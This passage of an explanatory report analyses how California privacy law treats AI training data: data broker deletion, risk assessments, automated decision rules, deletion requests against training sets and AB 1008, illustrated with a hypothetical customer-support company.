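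By early October 2026, more than 550,000 people had signed up, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data about 70% of them. In *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, Smalley (2026) put the number of users above 600,000 by late November. These figures come from CalPrivacy, which relies on brokers' own reports. Independent audits don't start until 2028.

DROP works better for customer profiles than for the material that most often trains language models. Brokers do not have to delete publicly available information, which covers much of what companies scrape from the web. Brokers also need identifiers they can compare to match a request to a person's data. A marketing database contains email addresses, but a collection of chats or photographs may identify a person only by a name in a sentence or by a face. The regulations do not specify how a broker should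 search running text.

### Which brokers sell to AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) requires a data broker to disclose, when it registers, whether it sold consumers' data to, or shared it with, a developer of a generative AI system in the past year. The broker must answer similar questions about foreign actors, law enforcement and other government buyers. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a system that generates content such as text or images. The support company might qualify as a developer once it fine-tunes a model, depending on whether fine-tuning counts as substantial modification.

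The disclosure is a yes or no answer that does not name the buyer, describe the data or show whether anyone trained on it. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory for brokers, gives the example of a start-up "designing the fastest chatbot on the market" that buys data from a broker with location records. The advisory raises but doesn't answer the question of whether the start-up is a developer. If the chatbot generates its own replies, the start-up should count as one, even if it bought the data only to find customers. A broker could truthfully answer no if it sold data to a reseller that then sold it to a developer.

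Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that 32 brokers have so far reported selling data to AI developers, and that little is known about how the developers use it. The true number may be higher, because many brokers skip other required disclosures and may well be careless with this one too. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) describes a review of the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in 2025. Only 9% met every duty to report on the privacy requests they received, and 45% gave the agency no figures at all. The review did not check brokers' answers about AI sales, which they first gave in 2026.

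CalPrivacy treats a wrong answer in a broker's registration as a failure to register, which carries a penalty of $200 a day. It has already penalised brokers that registered late or not at all. Its *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), which went to the agency's board in August, would add this interpretation to the rules by counting a broker as registered only if its information is complete and accurate.

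### A model already trained on broker data

Suppose a developer bought a file of consumer profiles from a data broker in March 2026 and trained a model on it in April. In September, a man in the file used DROP to request deletion. The broker deleted his profile and told its service providers to do the same, but the DROP regulations do not require it to tell buyers such as the developer. The developer still has the file, and the model is unchanged.

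The request does affect later training, because the broker is not allowed to sell new information about the man. If the developer buys a fresh file next year, he should be missing from it, and a model trained only on that file will learn nothing from his profile. From 1 January 2027 he can also ask the developer to delete the purchased records, under the wider deletion right in the bill that the California Privacy Protection Agency sponsored. But he would first have to work out which developer has them, and the registry doesn't show this.

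If the broker trained its own model, for example to score people's likely spending, it must delete the man's stored score, because the score is an inference about him. The DROP regulations do not mention the model that produced the score.

A contract can do more than the platform does. If the support company buys chats, it could require the seller to send a monthly list of deleted records, then remove those records from its own training files before each run. The required terms for third parties include a similar example, in which a seller requires a buyer to prove that it no longer keeps the information of people who opted out. The seller has to delete the records anyway, so producing the list should take little extra work. The company would have to store the seller's record number with each chat to know which chats to remove.

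## Assessing the risk before training starts

Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to carry out a risk assessment before it starts any of six kinds of processing, including some model training. The support company must find out whether training its reply assistant is on the list before its engineers export the first chat, because exporting and labelling count as processing.

### Which projects need an assessment

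Section 7150 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations lists the six activities:

- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information
- using automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision about a consumer
- using software to infer traits such as ability, health or reliability from systematic observation of the business's own job applicants, students, employees or contractors
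- using software to infer such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic, a food pantry or a church
- processing personal information that the business intends to use to train certain technologies

The training item, § 7150(b)(6), covers two groups of technology. The first is ADMT for a significant decision, meaning one to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work, pay or healthcare. The second is technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity, or identifies or profiles people by their bodies or voices. A model that only writes text is in neither group, regardless of how many people's messages it was trained on. CalPrivacy's *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect* describes the duty as covering "using or training certain automated technologies", which excludes most of the models that companies now train on customers' text.

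The phrase "intends to use" includes permitting others to use something and advertising its use, so a firm that markets its screening model to employers needs an assessment even if it never uses the model in its own hiring. The support company could face the same issue if it sold a general writing model under a licence that let buyers use it to reject job applicants, because a regulator could argue that the company permits that use. A clause forbidding it would be a simple fix.

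The definition of ADMT narrows the rule again, because a technology qualifies only if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a ranked list with one click does not meet these conditions. Whether a training project needs an assessment can therefore depend on how other people will work with the model a year later, which the engineers may not know.

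### What counts as training

The regulations define "train" only for § 7150(b)(6) and the rule on passing automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to other businesses. The definition covers any process in which a technology finds patterns in data, learns a sequence of steps or is "taught to generate a desired output". The examples are adjusting an algorithm's parameters, improving the algorithm that determines how a model learns, and "iterating the datasets fed into ADMT".

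Fine-tuning adjusts parameters, so it is clearly training. A hiring tool might instead use a model with fixed weights and compare each applicant with a searchable store of past agents' replies. Most engineers would not call changing that store training, because it alters no weights. But it changes the data that the company feeds into the tool, so it is arguably training too.

The wide definition makes little difference to the support company's main project, because the rule applies only to the listed technologies. The company could train a reply assistant on all 12 million chats, and § 7150(b)(6) would not apply.

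### Why the reply assistant probably needs one anyway

Processing sensitive personal information triggers a risk assessment on its own, however little is processed. Filtering out chats about health reduces the problem, but the filter will miss some and has to process chats to find the rest. The company could argue that health information is sensitive only if a business has "collected and analyzed" it, and that training a model to write polite replies doesn't analyze anyone's health. That argument is reasonable for the training run but weak for a filter that sorts chats by illness.

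Other kinds of information are sensitive whether or not the business analyzes them. Some customers will have typed a password next to an account name, mentioned their immigration status, or said that they are 14. The contents of text messages are also sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and the woman in Fresno thought she was writing to the shop. If a website chat counts as a text message, nearly every transcript is sensitive. That reading stretches the words, but the regulations don't rule it out.

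Evaluating the company's own agents could also bring the project within the rules. The assistant is meant to imitate the best agents, so someone has to identify them. If software does this by scoring their stored chats, the company is using automated processing to infer performance at work, probably from systematic observation. Having reviewers rate the replies by hand would not meet this condition.

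With 12 million transcripts, the company can't credibly claim that none of them contains sensitive information. It should do the assessment.

### The steps

Section 7152 sets out what the business must work through:

1. Purpose: the business states why it is processing the information, and generic phrases such as "to improve our services" are not allowed. Cutting the time that customers wait for a reply would do.
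2. Data: it lists the categories of information, including sensitive ones, and the minimum it needs.
3. Operations: it describes its sources and methods, how long it will keep each category, roughly how many consumers are involved, what it has told them and who else receives the data. If it will use ADMT for a significant decision, it also explains the technology's logic and output.
4. Benefits: it identifies the gains to itself, consumers, other stakeholders and the public, again in specific terms.
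5. Negative impacts: it identifies the harms to privacy and their causes. The regulations give eight examples, among them discrimination, loss of control over one's information, and embarrassment.
6. Safeguards: it lists the protections it plans. The suggestions include encryption and differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no single record affects the model much.
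7. Decision: it records whether it will go ahead. Someone with a say in that decision must approve the assessment, and the report gives the approver's name and the date.

The employees who handle the data must take part in the assessment, so lawyers can't write it without the engineers who build the export. The business may also consult outsiders, such as experts on bias or some of the affected consumers. Its service providers, here the labelling firm and the AI vendor, must supply the relevant facts they hold.

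Step 5 is the hardest for a trained model because a list of its inputs does not show everything it can output. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Request for Input Emerging Technology Inference and Identifiability* (2026) describes systems that learn to associate shopping history, typing speed or scrolling with a person's race, politics or mental health. A hiring model trained only on support replies could similarly pick up clues to an agent's first language, although nobody recorded it.

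The business must *document* the purpose, data, operations, safeguards and decision in a risk assessment report, but it need only *identify* the benefits and negative impacts, which the definition of the report leaves out. A regulator who asks for the report may therefore see the decision without the benefits and negative impacts the business weighed to reach it. However, Section 7155 requires a business to "conduct and document" the assessment as a whole, so a careful company will write down all seven steps.

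Under § 7154, the goal of an assessment is "restricting or prohibiting" processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. The 2024 proposal prohibited such processing outright, but the agency replaced the prohibition with the Act's statement of the goal. A business that finds that the risks outweigh the benefits and trains anyway has not clearly violated § 7154. But it would have trouble showing that the training was proportionate, and its own assessment would be evidence against it.

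### Two assessments for the support company

Here are shortened versions for the reply assistant and a hiring screener that would automatically reject low-scoring applicants and that the company would also sell to other employers.

| Step | Reply assistant | Hiring screener |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft replies about deliveries and refunds so that customers wait less | Score applicants' sample replies and reject the lowest |
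| Data | 50,000 masked chats, the smallest set that worked in tests; stray health details | Agents' replies and quality ratings; invented customer questions |
| Operations | Labelling firm and AI vendor have access; notice beside the chat window; export deleted after 90 days | Notice to agents; model sold to employers; scores decide who gets an interview |
| Benefits | Faster answers for customers, less typing for agents | Less reading for recruiters, quicker answers for applicants |
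| Negative impacts | A customer's address appears in a reply to a stranger; people who wrote before the notice had no say | Capable people lose jobs because they write differently; agents lose control of their work records |
| Safeguards | Masking, no duplicates, no health chats, leak tests, an agent checks every draft | Bias tests by an outside expert, appeals to a recruiter |
| Decision | Go ahead | Build a pilot; score no real applicants yet |

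The assistant's main risk is a leak, and the safeguards address it directly. The benefits are modest, but the people whose data the company uses share some of them if they contact the shop again. Changing the data row to all 12 million transcripts would alter the result, because a leak would be more likely and, by the company's own tests, the drafts would be no better.

The screener is harder to justify because the benefits go mostly to employers, while the applicants it wrongly rejects bear the worst harm. The company must also finish the assessment before processing the training data, but it can't test the screener for bias until it has trained it. To get around this, the company could first assess a pilot with a narrower purpose, run the tests, and then use the results in a fuller assessment.

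Having a recruiter properly review every application would be a better safeguard than appeals. The screener, as the company used it, would then no longer be ADMT, so § 7150(b)(6) would stop applying to the company's own hiring. The company would still need the assessment if it let buyers run the screener without such a review.

### Giving the model to another business

Under § 7153, a business that trains ADMT on personal information and supplies it to another business for significant decisions must give the recipient all available facts it needs for its own risk assessment. An employer that bought the screener could expect to learn whose replies trained it, how the supplier rated them, and what the bias tests found. A supplier that ran no bias tests would have no results to disclose.

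The section doesn't apply to the reply assistant, which makes no significant decisions. Training facial recognition software requires a risk assessment, but the section applies to that software only if a buyer will use it as automated decisionmaking technology for a significant decision.

### Deadlines

A business must assess a new project before it starts. For listed processing that began before the rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and still continues, the business has until 31 December 2027. The agency's published text of § 7155 leaves the effective date blank, but the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) confirms it.

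A company that has retrained a face recognition model every month since 2024 therefore has until the end of 2027 to complete its risk assessment. The support company hasn't begun fine-tuning, so it must complete its assessment first. A business that finished training a model in 2025 and never trains it again doesn't need an assessment for that training, though it may need one for using the model.

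The business must review each assessment at least every three years. After a material change, it must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days. If the leak tests show the assistant reciting phone numbers, that is a material change because the safeguards work less well than the company assumed. Going from 50,000 chats to 250,000 could also be a material change. One assessment can cover similar activities with similar risks, so fine-tuning a separate version for each shop would not require hundreds of assessments. The business must keep its assessments for five years or as long as the processing lasts, whichever is longer.

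A business must send CalPrivacy summary information about its risk assessments. The summary for assessments done in 2026 and 2027 is due by 1 April 2028, and summaries of later assessments are due by 1 April of the year after the assessment. Each summary gives the number of assessments for each listed activity and the categories of information involved, and an executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to provide them.

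These counts will be the first official figures on Californian businesses that train on personal information. They will be crude, because they will combine hiring models and face recognition in a single number and leave out most language models.

### How the training rule shrank

The final rules are much narrower than CalPrivacy's first version. The agency released drafts in July 2024 and began formal rulemaking that November, according to the law firm summary Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The main changes between that November and the final text were these:

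| Subject | November 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs an assessment | Also covered generative models and deepfakes | Significant decisions; identifying or profiling people by face or body |
| Test for the trained technology | What it could do | What the business intends |
| ADMT | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces or substantially replaces them |
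| Significant decisions | Also covered insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Lending, housing, education, work, healthcare |
| Sent to the agency | Shortened assessments | Counts, categories and an attestation |

Under the November version, the reply assistant would have needed an assessment because it is a generative model, regardless of any question about passwords or text messages. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) included an example similar to the hiring screener, in which a business uses a spreadsheet to run a statistical analysis of its best managers, then looks for the same traits in junior staff to decide whom to promote. The draft classified this as ADMT. The agency later deleted the example as unnecessary, and the same process would now fall outside the definition if a manager properly reviewed the results.

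Most of the pressure came from business and the governor. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued in February 2025 that the draft exceeded the agency's authority, conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions, and intruded on the legislature's and governor's work on automated decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the board not to regulate the AI market too heavily, and StateScoop attributes the removal of the words "artificial intelligence" to this lobbying.

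On 4 April the board told its staff to narrow the ADMT rules (Privacy World, *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business*, 2025). The revised text of 9 May no longer defined artificial intelligence, because the agency had removed the provisions that used the term.

Consumer advocates objected to the revision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued in June that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, so rules that exclude tools for assisting human deciders do not reflect how decisions are made. The agency made no further substantive changes before the board adopted the text in July. When the rules received final approval that September, the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described them as "responsive to the realities of business implementation" in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen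 Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The Chamber's objection to the agency's authority is weak for risk assessments, since the Act directs the agency to require them where processing poses a significant risk to privacy, and the agency could reasonably decide that training does. The objection is stronger against a right to opt out of training, because the Act refers to opting out of a business's *use* of ADMT. EPIC is right that a recruiter can satisfy all three conditions for human involvement on paper and still follow the score every time. But it describes the definition as covering only tools that "fully replace" people, while the final text also covers decisions that a person approves without meaningful review.

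Dropping generative models was the larger loss for privacy. An assessment would have taken the support company a few days and made it think about leaks before training. Goodwin's law firm summary, *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), is still correct that the rules "very much impact AI", but for a company training a chatbot the impact now comes mostly through sensitive data. CalPrivacy described the narrower definitions of ADMT and significant decisions as choices "at this time" and may revisit them.

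### Whether the ADMT rights reach training

From 1 January 2027, a business that uses ADMT for significant decisions must also give the people concerned three things:

- Notice: before using the technology, it explains the specific decision, how the technology works and what rights people have.
- Opt-out: people can tell the business not to use ADMT on them. There are exceptions, including one for hiring decisions and one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human.
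- Access: people can ask about the technology's logic and about the outcome in their own case, although the business may withhold trade secrets.

None of these rights covers training. The 2024 proposal did, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed "training uses" when it confined the rules to significant decisions. An applicant whom the screener rejects could therefore ask how it reached the score. An agent whose old chats the company used as training examples of good replies could not use these rights unless the company also scored her with the screener. If the company keeps an applicant's sample reply and adds it to the next training set, opting out of ADMT would not prevent that. The applicant would have to rely on the purpose test.

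## Handling a request to delete data held for training

The support company receives 1,200 deletion requests a month, or 14,400 a year. If each comes from a different person, 3.6% of its 400,000 Californian users make a request every year. Section 1798.105 of the Civil Code gives them the right to request deletion, and § 7022 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations sets out how a business must respond. Neither mentions training data, but the statute requires a business to delete information from "its records", and the regulations from its "existing systems", so the requirement covers a chat in an engineer's export as well as one in the main database.

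Many of these people will write to the shop, because they have never heard of the company behind the chat window. The shop must then pass the request on. If a customer writes to the company directly, the company may either follow the shop's instructions or reply that it can't act because it is only a service provider. It can give that reply about chats it merely stores for shops, but not about the copies it made to train its own assistant, since it most likely counts as a business for that use.

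### The procedure

Section 7022 and the rules around it on timing, verification and records amount to eight steps:

1. Receive the request. A business must offer at least two ways to ask, including a toll-free telephone number and, if it has a website, an online method. A business that operates only online and deals directly with its consumers may offer just an email address, to which it must add a web form or similar method from 1 January 2027.
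2. Acknowledge the request within 10 business days, and explain how verification works and when to expect an answer.
3. Verify that the person is the consumer whose information it holds.
4. Find every copy.
5. Erase the information, deidentify it or turn it into aggregate figures.
6. Notify service providers and contractors, and every third party to which it sold or shared the information.
7. Tell the person within 45 calendar days whether it has complied. It may take up to 90 days if necessary, provided that it explains the delay.
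8. Keep a record of the request and the response for at least 24 months.

The support company reaches most customers only through a shop, so it probably needs the telephone line. The 45 days run from the day the request arrives, however long verification takes. If the company cannot verify the requester's identity in that time, it may refuse the request, but it must tell the person why.

How sure the company must be of the requester's identity depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm a false request could do. Under the regulations, deleting family photographs may require a high degree of certainty, while deleting browsing history may not. An old chat about a late parcel is closer to browsing history, although an impostor could use a deletion request to destroy a customer's proof that she complained. If the customer has a password-protected account, the company can verify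 her identity by asking her to sign in again before it deletes anything.

### Tracing one customer's chat

A woman in Fresno submits a deletion request through a company's web form on Monday 1 March 2027. The company must acknowledge the request by 15 March and respond by 15 April, or by 30 May if it extends the deadline.

Once it has verified her identity, the company should look for other copies of her chat before erasing it from the main database. If engineers stripped account numbers from a training export, which is good privacy practice, they also removed the easiest way to find her chat there. They can still search the export for a distinctive sentence from the chat, but only while they have the original.

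The labelled copy includes the reviewer's "diabetes supplies" tag. The company might argue that it doesn't have to delete the tag because the tag is the reviewer's inference, not information collected from the consumer. CalPrivacy's rules for data brokers expressly extend deletion to inferences, but § 7022 doesn't mention them. Keeping the tag would gain the company nothing, though, since a topic tag is useless for training without its transcript.

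Embeddings are lists of numbers, so engineers can't search them for text. They can instead run the original transcript through the same embedding program again and look for a stored list that matches the result almost exactly. This fails if they have changed programs since, because each program produces different numbers. Some embedding databases also only mark an entry as deleted and erase it later. The regulations require a business to erase information "permanently and completely", so the company has to make sure the entry has been erased before it responds to the consumer.

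Training programs often read a prepared file in which software has already split the transcripts into pieces. A run that reuses a file prepared before the deletion will still train on the consumer's chat, even if every readable copy has been deleted.

The company also has an evaluation set, a fixed collection of chats that engineers keep out of training and use to compare one model with the next. They will be reluctant to change it, because scores on different tests are not comparable. If the set has 2,000 chats and requests fall evenly across users, the company will have to delete about 72 chats from it each year. The engineers can replace those chats and rerun the current model on the revised set, so that it and the next model are tested on the same chats.

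Deidentifying some of these copies may be easier than erasing them. The main obstacle to deidentifying the transcripts was that the originals were still in the main database. For this customer, that obstacle disappears once the company has erased her original and the backups have expired. Her masked chat could then stay in the training set if it said only "Where is my parcel?", but it probably has to be erased because its details would still identify her.

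Backups follow a looser rule. The company may leave her chat in an archive or backup until it restores that system or next uses it for a sale, a disclosure or a commercial purpose. The Attorney General's office has said that this only delays the duty to delete, according to an answer on the legal news site JD Supra. Another article on JD Supra suggests that the rule is probably meant to let a business wait until it opens the backup for some separate purpose. Training a product is a commercial purpose, so an engineer who pulls old transcripts from a backup to enlarge the training set ends the delay, and must first remove the data of everyone who has asked for deletion since the company made the copy.

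The labelling firm and the AI vendor must also delete their copies and tell their own subcontractors to do the same. The company can send both firms a weekly list of transcript numbers and ask for documents showing that the chats have been deleted, as the regulations suggest for service provider contracts. The vendor may have added her chat to a dataset it uses to improve its services, which § 7050 sometimes permits. The vendor must still delete that copy, because it obtained the chat under its contract with the company.

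If the company had sold her chat, it would have to notify the buyer, however long ago the sale was. An opt-out of sale does not apply to earlier sales in this way. The regulations do not explicitly state that the buyer must then delete the chat, but the buyer's contract must require the same level of privacy protection that the Act demands of the seller. A careful seller would write the duty to delete into the contract.

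When a company responds to a deletion request, it must tell the consumer that it will keep a record of the request. The regulations also allow the company to let her choose, when she makes the request, to delete only some of her data, as long as it also offers a single option to delete everything. For example, she could have her chats removed from the training data but keep her order history in case she needs a refund.

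### How a deleted chat comes back

Companies usually refresh their training sets regularly. A program might run every Sunday, copying new and changed chats from the main database and from files that the shops upload. Suppose that in June the Fresno customer's shop moves to new software and uploads its whole chat history again. The history still includes her chat because she sent her deletion request to the company, and nobody told the shop. A business has to notify its service providers and the buyers of the data, but the shop is neither. The next refresh puts her chat back into the training set after the company has told her it was deleted.

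A restored backup can do the same. So can an engineer who reruns an old experiment from a saved version of the dataset.

The regulations do not clearly forbid a business from letting deleted information return to its records. The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft would have required businesses to ensure that deleted information "remains" deleted, according to *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Advances New Regulations at November Meeting*, a summary by the advertising trade association 4As. The agency removed those provisions from § 7022 before it adopted the final text. It kept a similar duty for corrections, under which a business that refreshes its records from a data broker must make sure that the update doesn't override a corrected entry. A business could infer that it has no such duty for deletions.

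The inference fails if the chat came back from one of the company's own old copies, because the company never fully erased it. It is stronger if someone else has since supplied the information, as the shop did. A message the customer sends in May is a different case, because it is new information that her March request doesn't cover.

The company can prevent most of these failures by storing each training set as a list of transcript numbers instead of a file of text, and fetching the text from the main database at the start of every run. Later runs will then leave out any chat the company has erased. The company also needs to check every upload and restored backup against a list of completed deletions. The regulations allow it to keep a record of requests for this purpose.

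### Information from other sources

Until the end of 2026, a business must delete only the personal information it collected *from* the person who asks. From 1 January 2027, under Senate Bill 923 (Chapter 482 of the Statutes of 2026), a person can ask a business to delete any personal information it "has collected from or about the consumer" (chaptered text, CalMatters, 2026). The words "or about" are new. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 14, and no senator voted against it at any stage (LegiScan, *CA SB923*, 2026).

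Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, was thinking of retailers that buy shopping histories and demographic data to fill out their customer records. For a company that trains models, the wider right also covers chats it bought and scraped material that isn't publicly available. It extends to people who have never used the chat window. If the Fresno customer mentioned that her neighbour Ray Ortiz collects her parcels when she is in hospital, the company got his name from her rather than from him. It can refuse his deletion request on that ground alone in 2026, but not in 2027.

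Mr Ortiz would still have trouble getting the sentence deleted. He probably doesn't know it exists, and a search of customer accounts won't find it. If the company searches the text for his name, it can't easily tell whether a match refers to him or to another Ray Ortiz, and it may refuse a request that it cannot verify.

The bill adds a rule for information that a business got from a source other than the consumer. The business complies if it keeps a record of the request and only the data needed to ensure that the information remains deleted, and uses that data for nothing else. The business must still delete the information, since information can only "remain" deleted if the business has deleted it. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which sponsored the bill, describes the record as a suppression list, which a business checks when it receives new data from others.

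The bill's rule handles the shop's upload better than the current regulations do, because it gives the company a clear reason to compare each upload with its list. Sourcepoint, a privacy software company, notes in *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026) that the bill doesn't specify how often a business must screen incoming data or how long it must keep the list. For training data, the natural time to screen is at every import. The rule works badly for people like Mr Ortiz, though, because to recognise him in future chats, the company would have to keep his name and perhaps his address, which is more than the original sentence contained.

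A coalition of business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it to let a business comply by "opting the consumer out of processing for non-exempt purposes". The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Consumer privacy requests* (2026) quotes the coalition's argument that Virginia's law offers both routes and that the wording would ensure "technical scalability" and help businesses prevent fraud. Sourcepoint counts sixteen states that let businesses comply by opting consumers out.

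In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Consumer privacy requests* (2026), committee staff replied that Proposition 24 gave people both a right to stop the sale and sharing of their information and a right to have it deleted, so letting businesses substitute one for the other would weaken what voters chose. This reply doesn't fully address the proposal, because the coalition had offered to stop all non-exempt *processing*, which would include training and goes much further than stopping sales. For the next model, the result could have been the same as deletion.

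The committee still reached the better answer. A chat that the company keeps but promises not to use can leak in a breach, and the next careless refresh can add it to a training set. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its promise. The concern about fraud was largely unnecessary, because the bill leaves the existing exceptions in place.

The regulations still define "request to delete" and "right to delete" in terms of information that a business collected "from the consumer". The California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) reworded the definition of the right to follow the statute more closely, when the statute still said "from". Both definitions point to section 1798.105, and an agency's definition can't take away a right that the legislature has granted, so a business that relied on the old wording in 2027 would be making a mistake.

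### The exceptions a developer might use

Section 1798.105(d) lets a business keep information despite a deletion request if keeping it is "reasonably necessary" for one of eight purposes. Some of these, such as completing a sale or obeying a legal duty, have little to do with training. Under § 7022, a business that relies on an exception must explain its refusal in detail, delete whatever the exception doesn't cover, and use what it keeps for no other purpose. If the company keeps the Fresno customer's chat because she is waiting for a refund, it must still remove the chat from the training set.

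Almost any developer would have trouble meeting the necessity requirement. Removing one chat from the 50,000 used to fine-tune a model doesn't noticeably change the model. Even taken together, a year's deletion requests would remove only about 1,800 of those chats, and the company has millions of others it could use instead.

Of the exceptions to deletion, security fits training best if the model detects fraud. Suppose a man collects refunds for 30 parcels that he falsely says never arrived, then asks the company to delete his records. If the company had to agree, fraudsters could remove the examples from which the model learns. The legislature's findings in SB 923 confirm that it intended businesses to keep such information when retention is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The company still cannot use his chats to train the reply assistant.

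The debugging exception has nearly the same wording as the debugging purpose, so it also covers repairs but not the new reply assistant. If the tool sent the Fresno customer's chat to the wrong team, engineers can keep the chat until they have fixed the fault and tested the repair, but they cannot keep it to improve drafts that are merely clumsy.

The research exception covers only "public or peer-reviewed" scientific, historical or statistical research. The person must have given informed consent, and deletion must be likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Product development meets none of these conditions. A company that used volunteers' chats in a published study of customer service would have a better case, but it would still have to show that deleting one volunteer's chats was likely to have that effect.

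**Free speech.** A developer might argue that building a model is expression. Even if a court accepted that, the exception would apply only if the company needed this customer's chat in order to speak, and a program that drafts replies about refunds can work without it. The exception also protects another consumer's speech, which is more useful to a discussion forum. If a user has written a post about Mr Ortiz, the forum can leave it up despite his request. It would be hard to extend that protection to training, because the user can publish the post whether or not the forum trains a model on it.

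The broadest exception to the right to delete lets a business keep information for "solely internal uses" that match what the consumer would expect from her relationship with the business and suit the context in which she provided the information. Two examples in the regulations' rules on discrimination help show its limits. A clothing shop may keep the email address and spending total of a customer who asks for deletion but wants to stay in the loyalty programme, although there the agency relies on the exception for services the customer has requested. An online bookseller that shows its coupons in pop-up windows may not keep a customer's email address, because it doesn't need the address to provide the coupons and keeping it is not reasonably aligned with her expectations. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the information is used to provide something the customer still receives.

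Training doesn't do that for a customer who has left. But the company has a reasonable reply, because the exception refers to expectations and context, which are also central to the purpose test. The company might argue that if fine-tuning on her chat was compatible with why she wrote, she would expect that use. A regulator could not simply answer that someone who asks for deletion no longer expects any use, because that is true of everyone who asks, and the exception would never apply.

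The exception for solely internal uses probably doesn't cover training on her chat, because the assistant's drafts reach other shops' customers and the company doesn't need her chat. A reading that protected training would also protect most kinds of analysis, leaving little of the right to delete. The company would be unwise to rely on this exception, which can't cover chats it bought because the consumer did not provide those to the company.

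### When the effort is too great

A business may also claim "disproportionate effort", which under the regulations means that responding would take time or resources that significantly outweigh the foreseeable effect on the consumer of not responding. Relevant factors include the size of the business and its technical limits.

Under § 7022, a business can claim disproportionate effort as a reason not to notify third parties that bought the information, and a service provider can claim it as a reason not to notify others who obtained information through it. The claim doesn't apply to a business's notice to its own service providers, and the step on erasing data doesn't mention it. The statute is less clear, because it puts the phrase at the end of a long sentence that covers all these duties. Section 7022 also lists disproportionate effort among the grounds a business might give for denying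 a request, which suggests that it can sometimes excuse a business from deleting the data. A developer could cite that passage when asked to delete one chat from an unlabelled export of millions.

A business would probably lose if it argued that deleting a chat from its training data took disproportionate effort. The regulations' example of disproportionate effort concerns a request for access to information that the business can't readily search, keeps only for legal or compliance reasons and never uses commercially, where a refusal would do the person no foreseeable harm. Training data is in commercial use, and harm is foreseeable because a model trained on the chat might repeat part of it.

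A business that has "failed to put in place adequate processes and procedures" for handling requests cannot claim that a request requires disproportionate effort. Without this rule, a company could excuse itself by keeping poor records. The regulations do not require a business to keep personal information solely to answer requests, but the support company already keeps the original transcripts with their identifiers. It could still protect customers by leaving identifiers out of its exports and linking each row to its transcript number in a separate table that only a few staff can access. This would take little work. Even without that table, software can search every export for all of a month's 1,200 customers in one pass, so the effort per person is small.

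### How often to train

Deleting a chat from the training set affects only later runs, so the company's training schedule decides how soon a model without it replaces the old one. Suppose the company takes five days to remove a person's chats from the training set. Once it fixes the list of chats for a run, it takes another ten days to train, test and release the model. A request that just misses one run waits for the next, so with runs *T* days apart the wait is between 15 and *T* + 15 days. If requests arrive evenly, the results are:

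| Time between runs | Longest wait | In the next model within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22 days | All requests | All requests |
| 28 days | 43 days | All requests | All requests |
| 31 days | 46 days | 97% | All requests |
| 61 days | 76 days | 49% | All requests |
| 92 days | 107 days | 33% | 82% |
| 365 days | 380 days | 8% | 21% |

Training runs on the first of every month would miss the 45-day deadline by a day for some people, while runs every four weeks would meet it for everyone. The deadline applies to erasing the records and answering the customer. Whether the Act also requires a new model is a separate question. The company shouldn't plan on the extension to 90 days, because the statute allows it only when "reasonably necessary", and a slow training schedule is the company's own choice.

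A small training set makes frequent runs less urgent. If all 12 million transcripts came from the 400,000 Californian users, each user would have 30 on average, and a random selection of 50,000 transcripts would include at least one from about 12% of those users. Only about 140 of each month's 1,200 requests would then affect the training set, compared with all 1,200 if the company trained on every transcript. The company could identify the requests that affect the set by checking its list of transcript numbers.

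## Whether a trained model must be changed or deleted

After the support company erases a customer's chat from its databases and training files, its reply assistant still runs on weights that the chat helped to set. Whether the company must also change the model depends on whether those weights contain personal information about the customer. A CCPA clause in effect since 1 January 2025 answers part of this question.

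### What AB 1008 says

The clause comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024). It provides that personal information "can exist in various formats", including physical formats such as paper and vinyl records, digital formats such as text and video files, and "abstract digital formats" such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

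The clause describes where personal information can exist and does not change the definition's exclusions. If an assistant can recite what a blogger published about her own divorce, that text is still publicly available information, and so excluded. An earlier version of the bill would have ended this exclusion for anything gathered through automated scraping, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dropped that part after trade associations objected.

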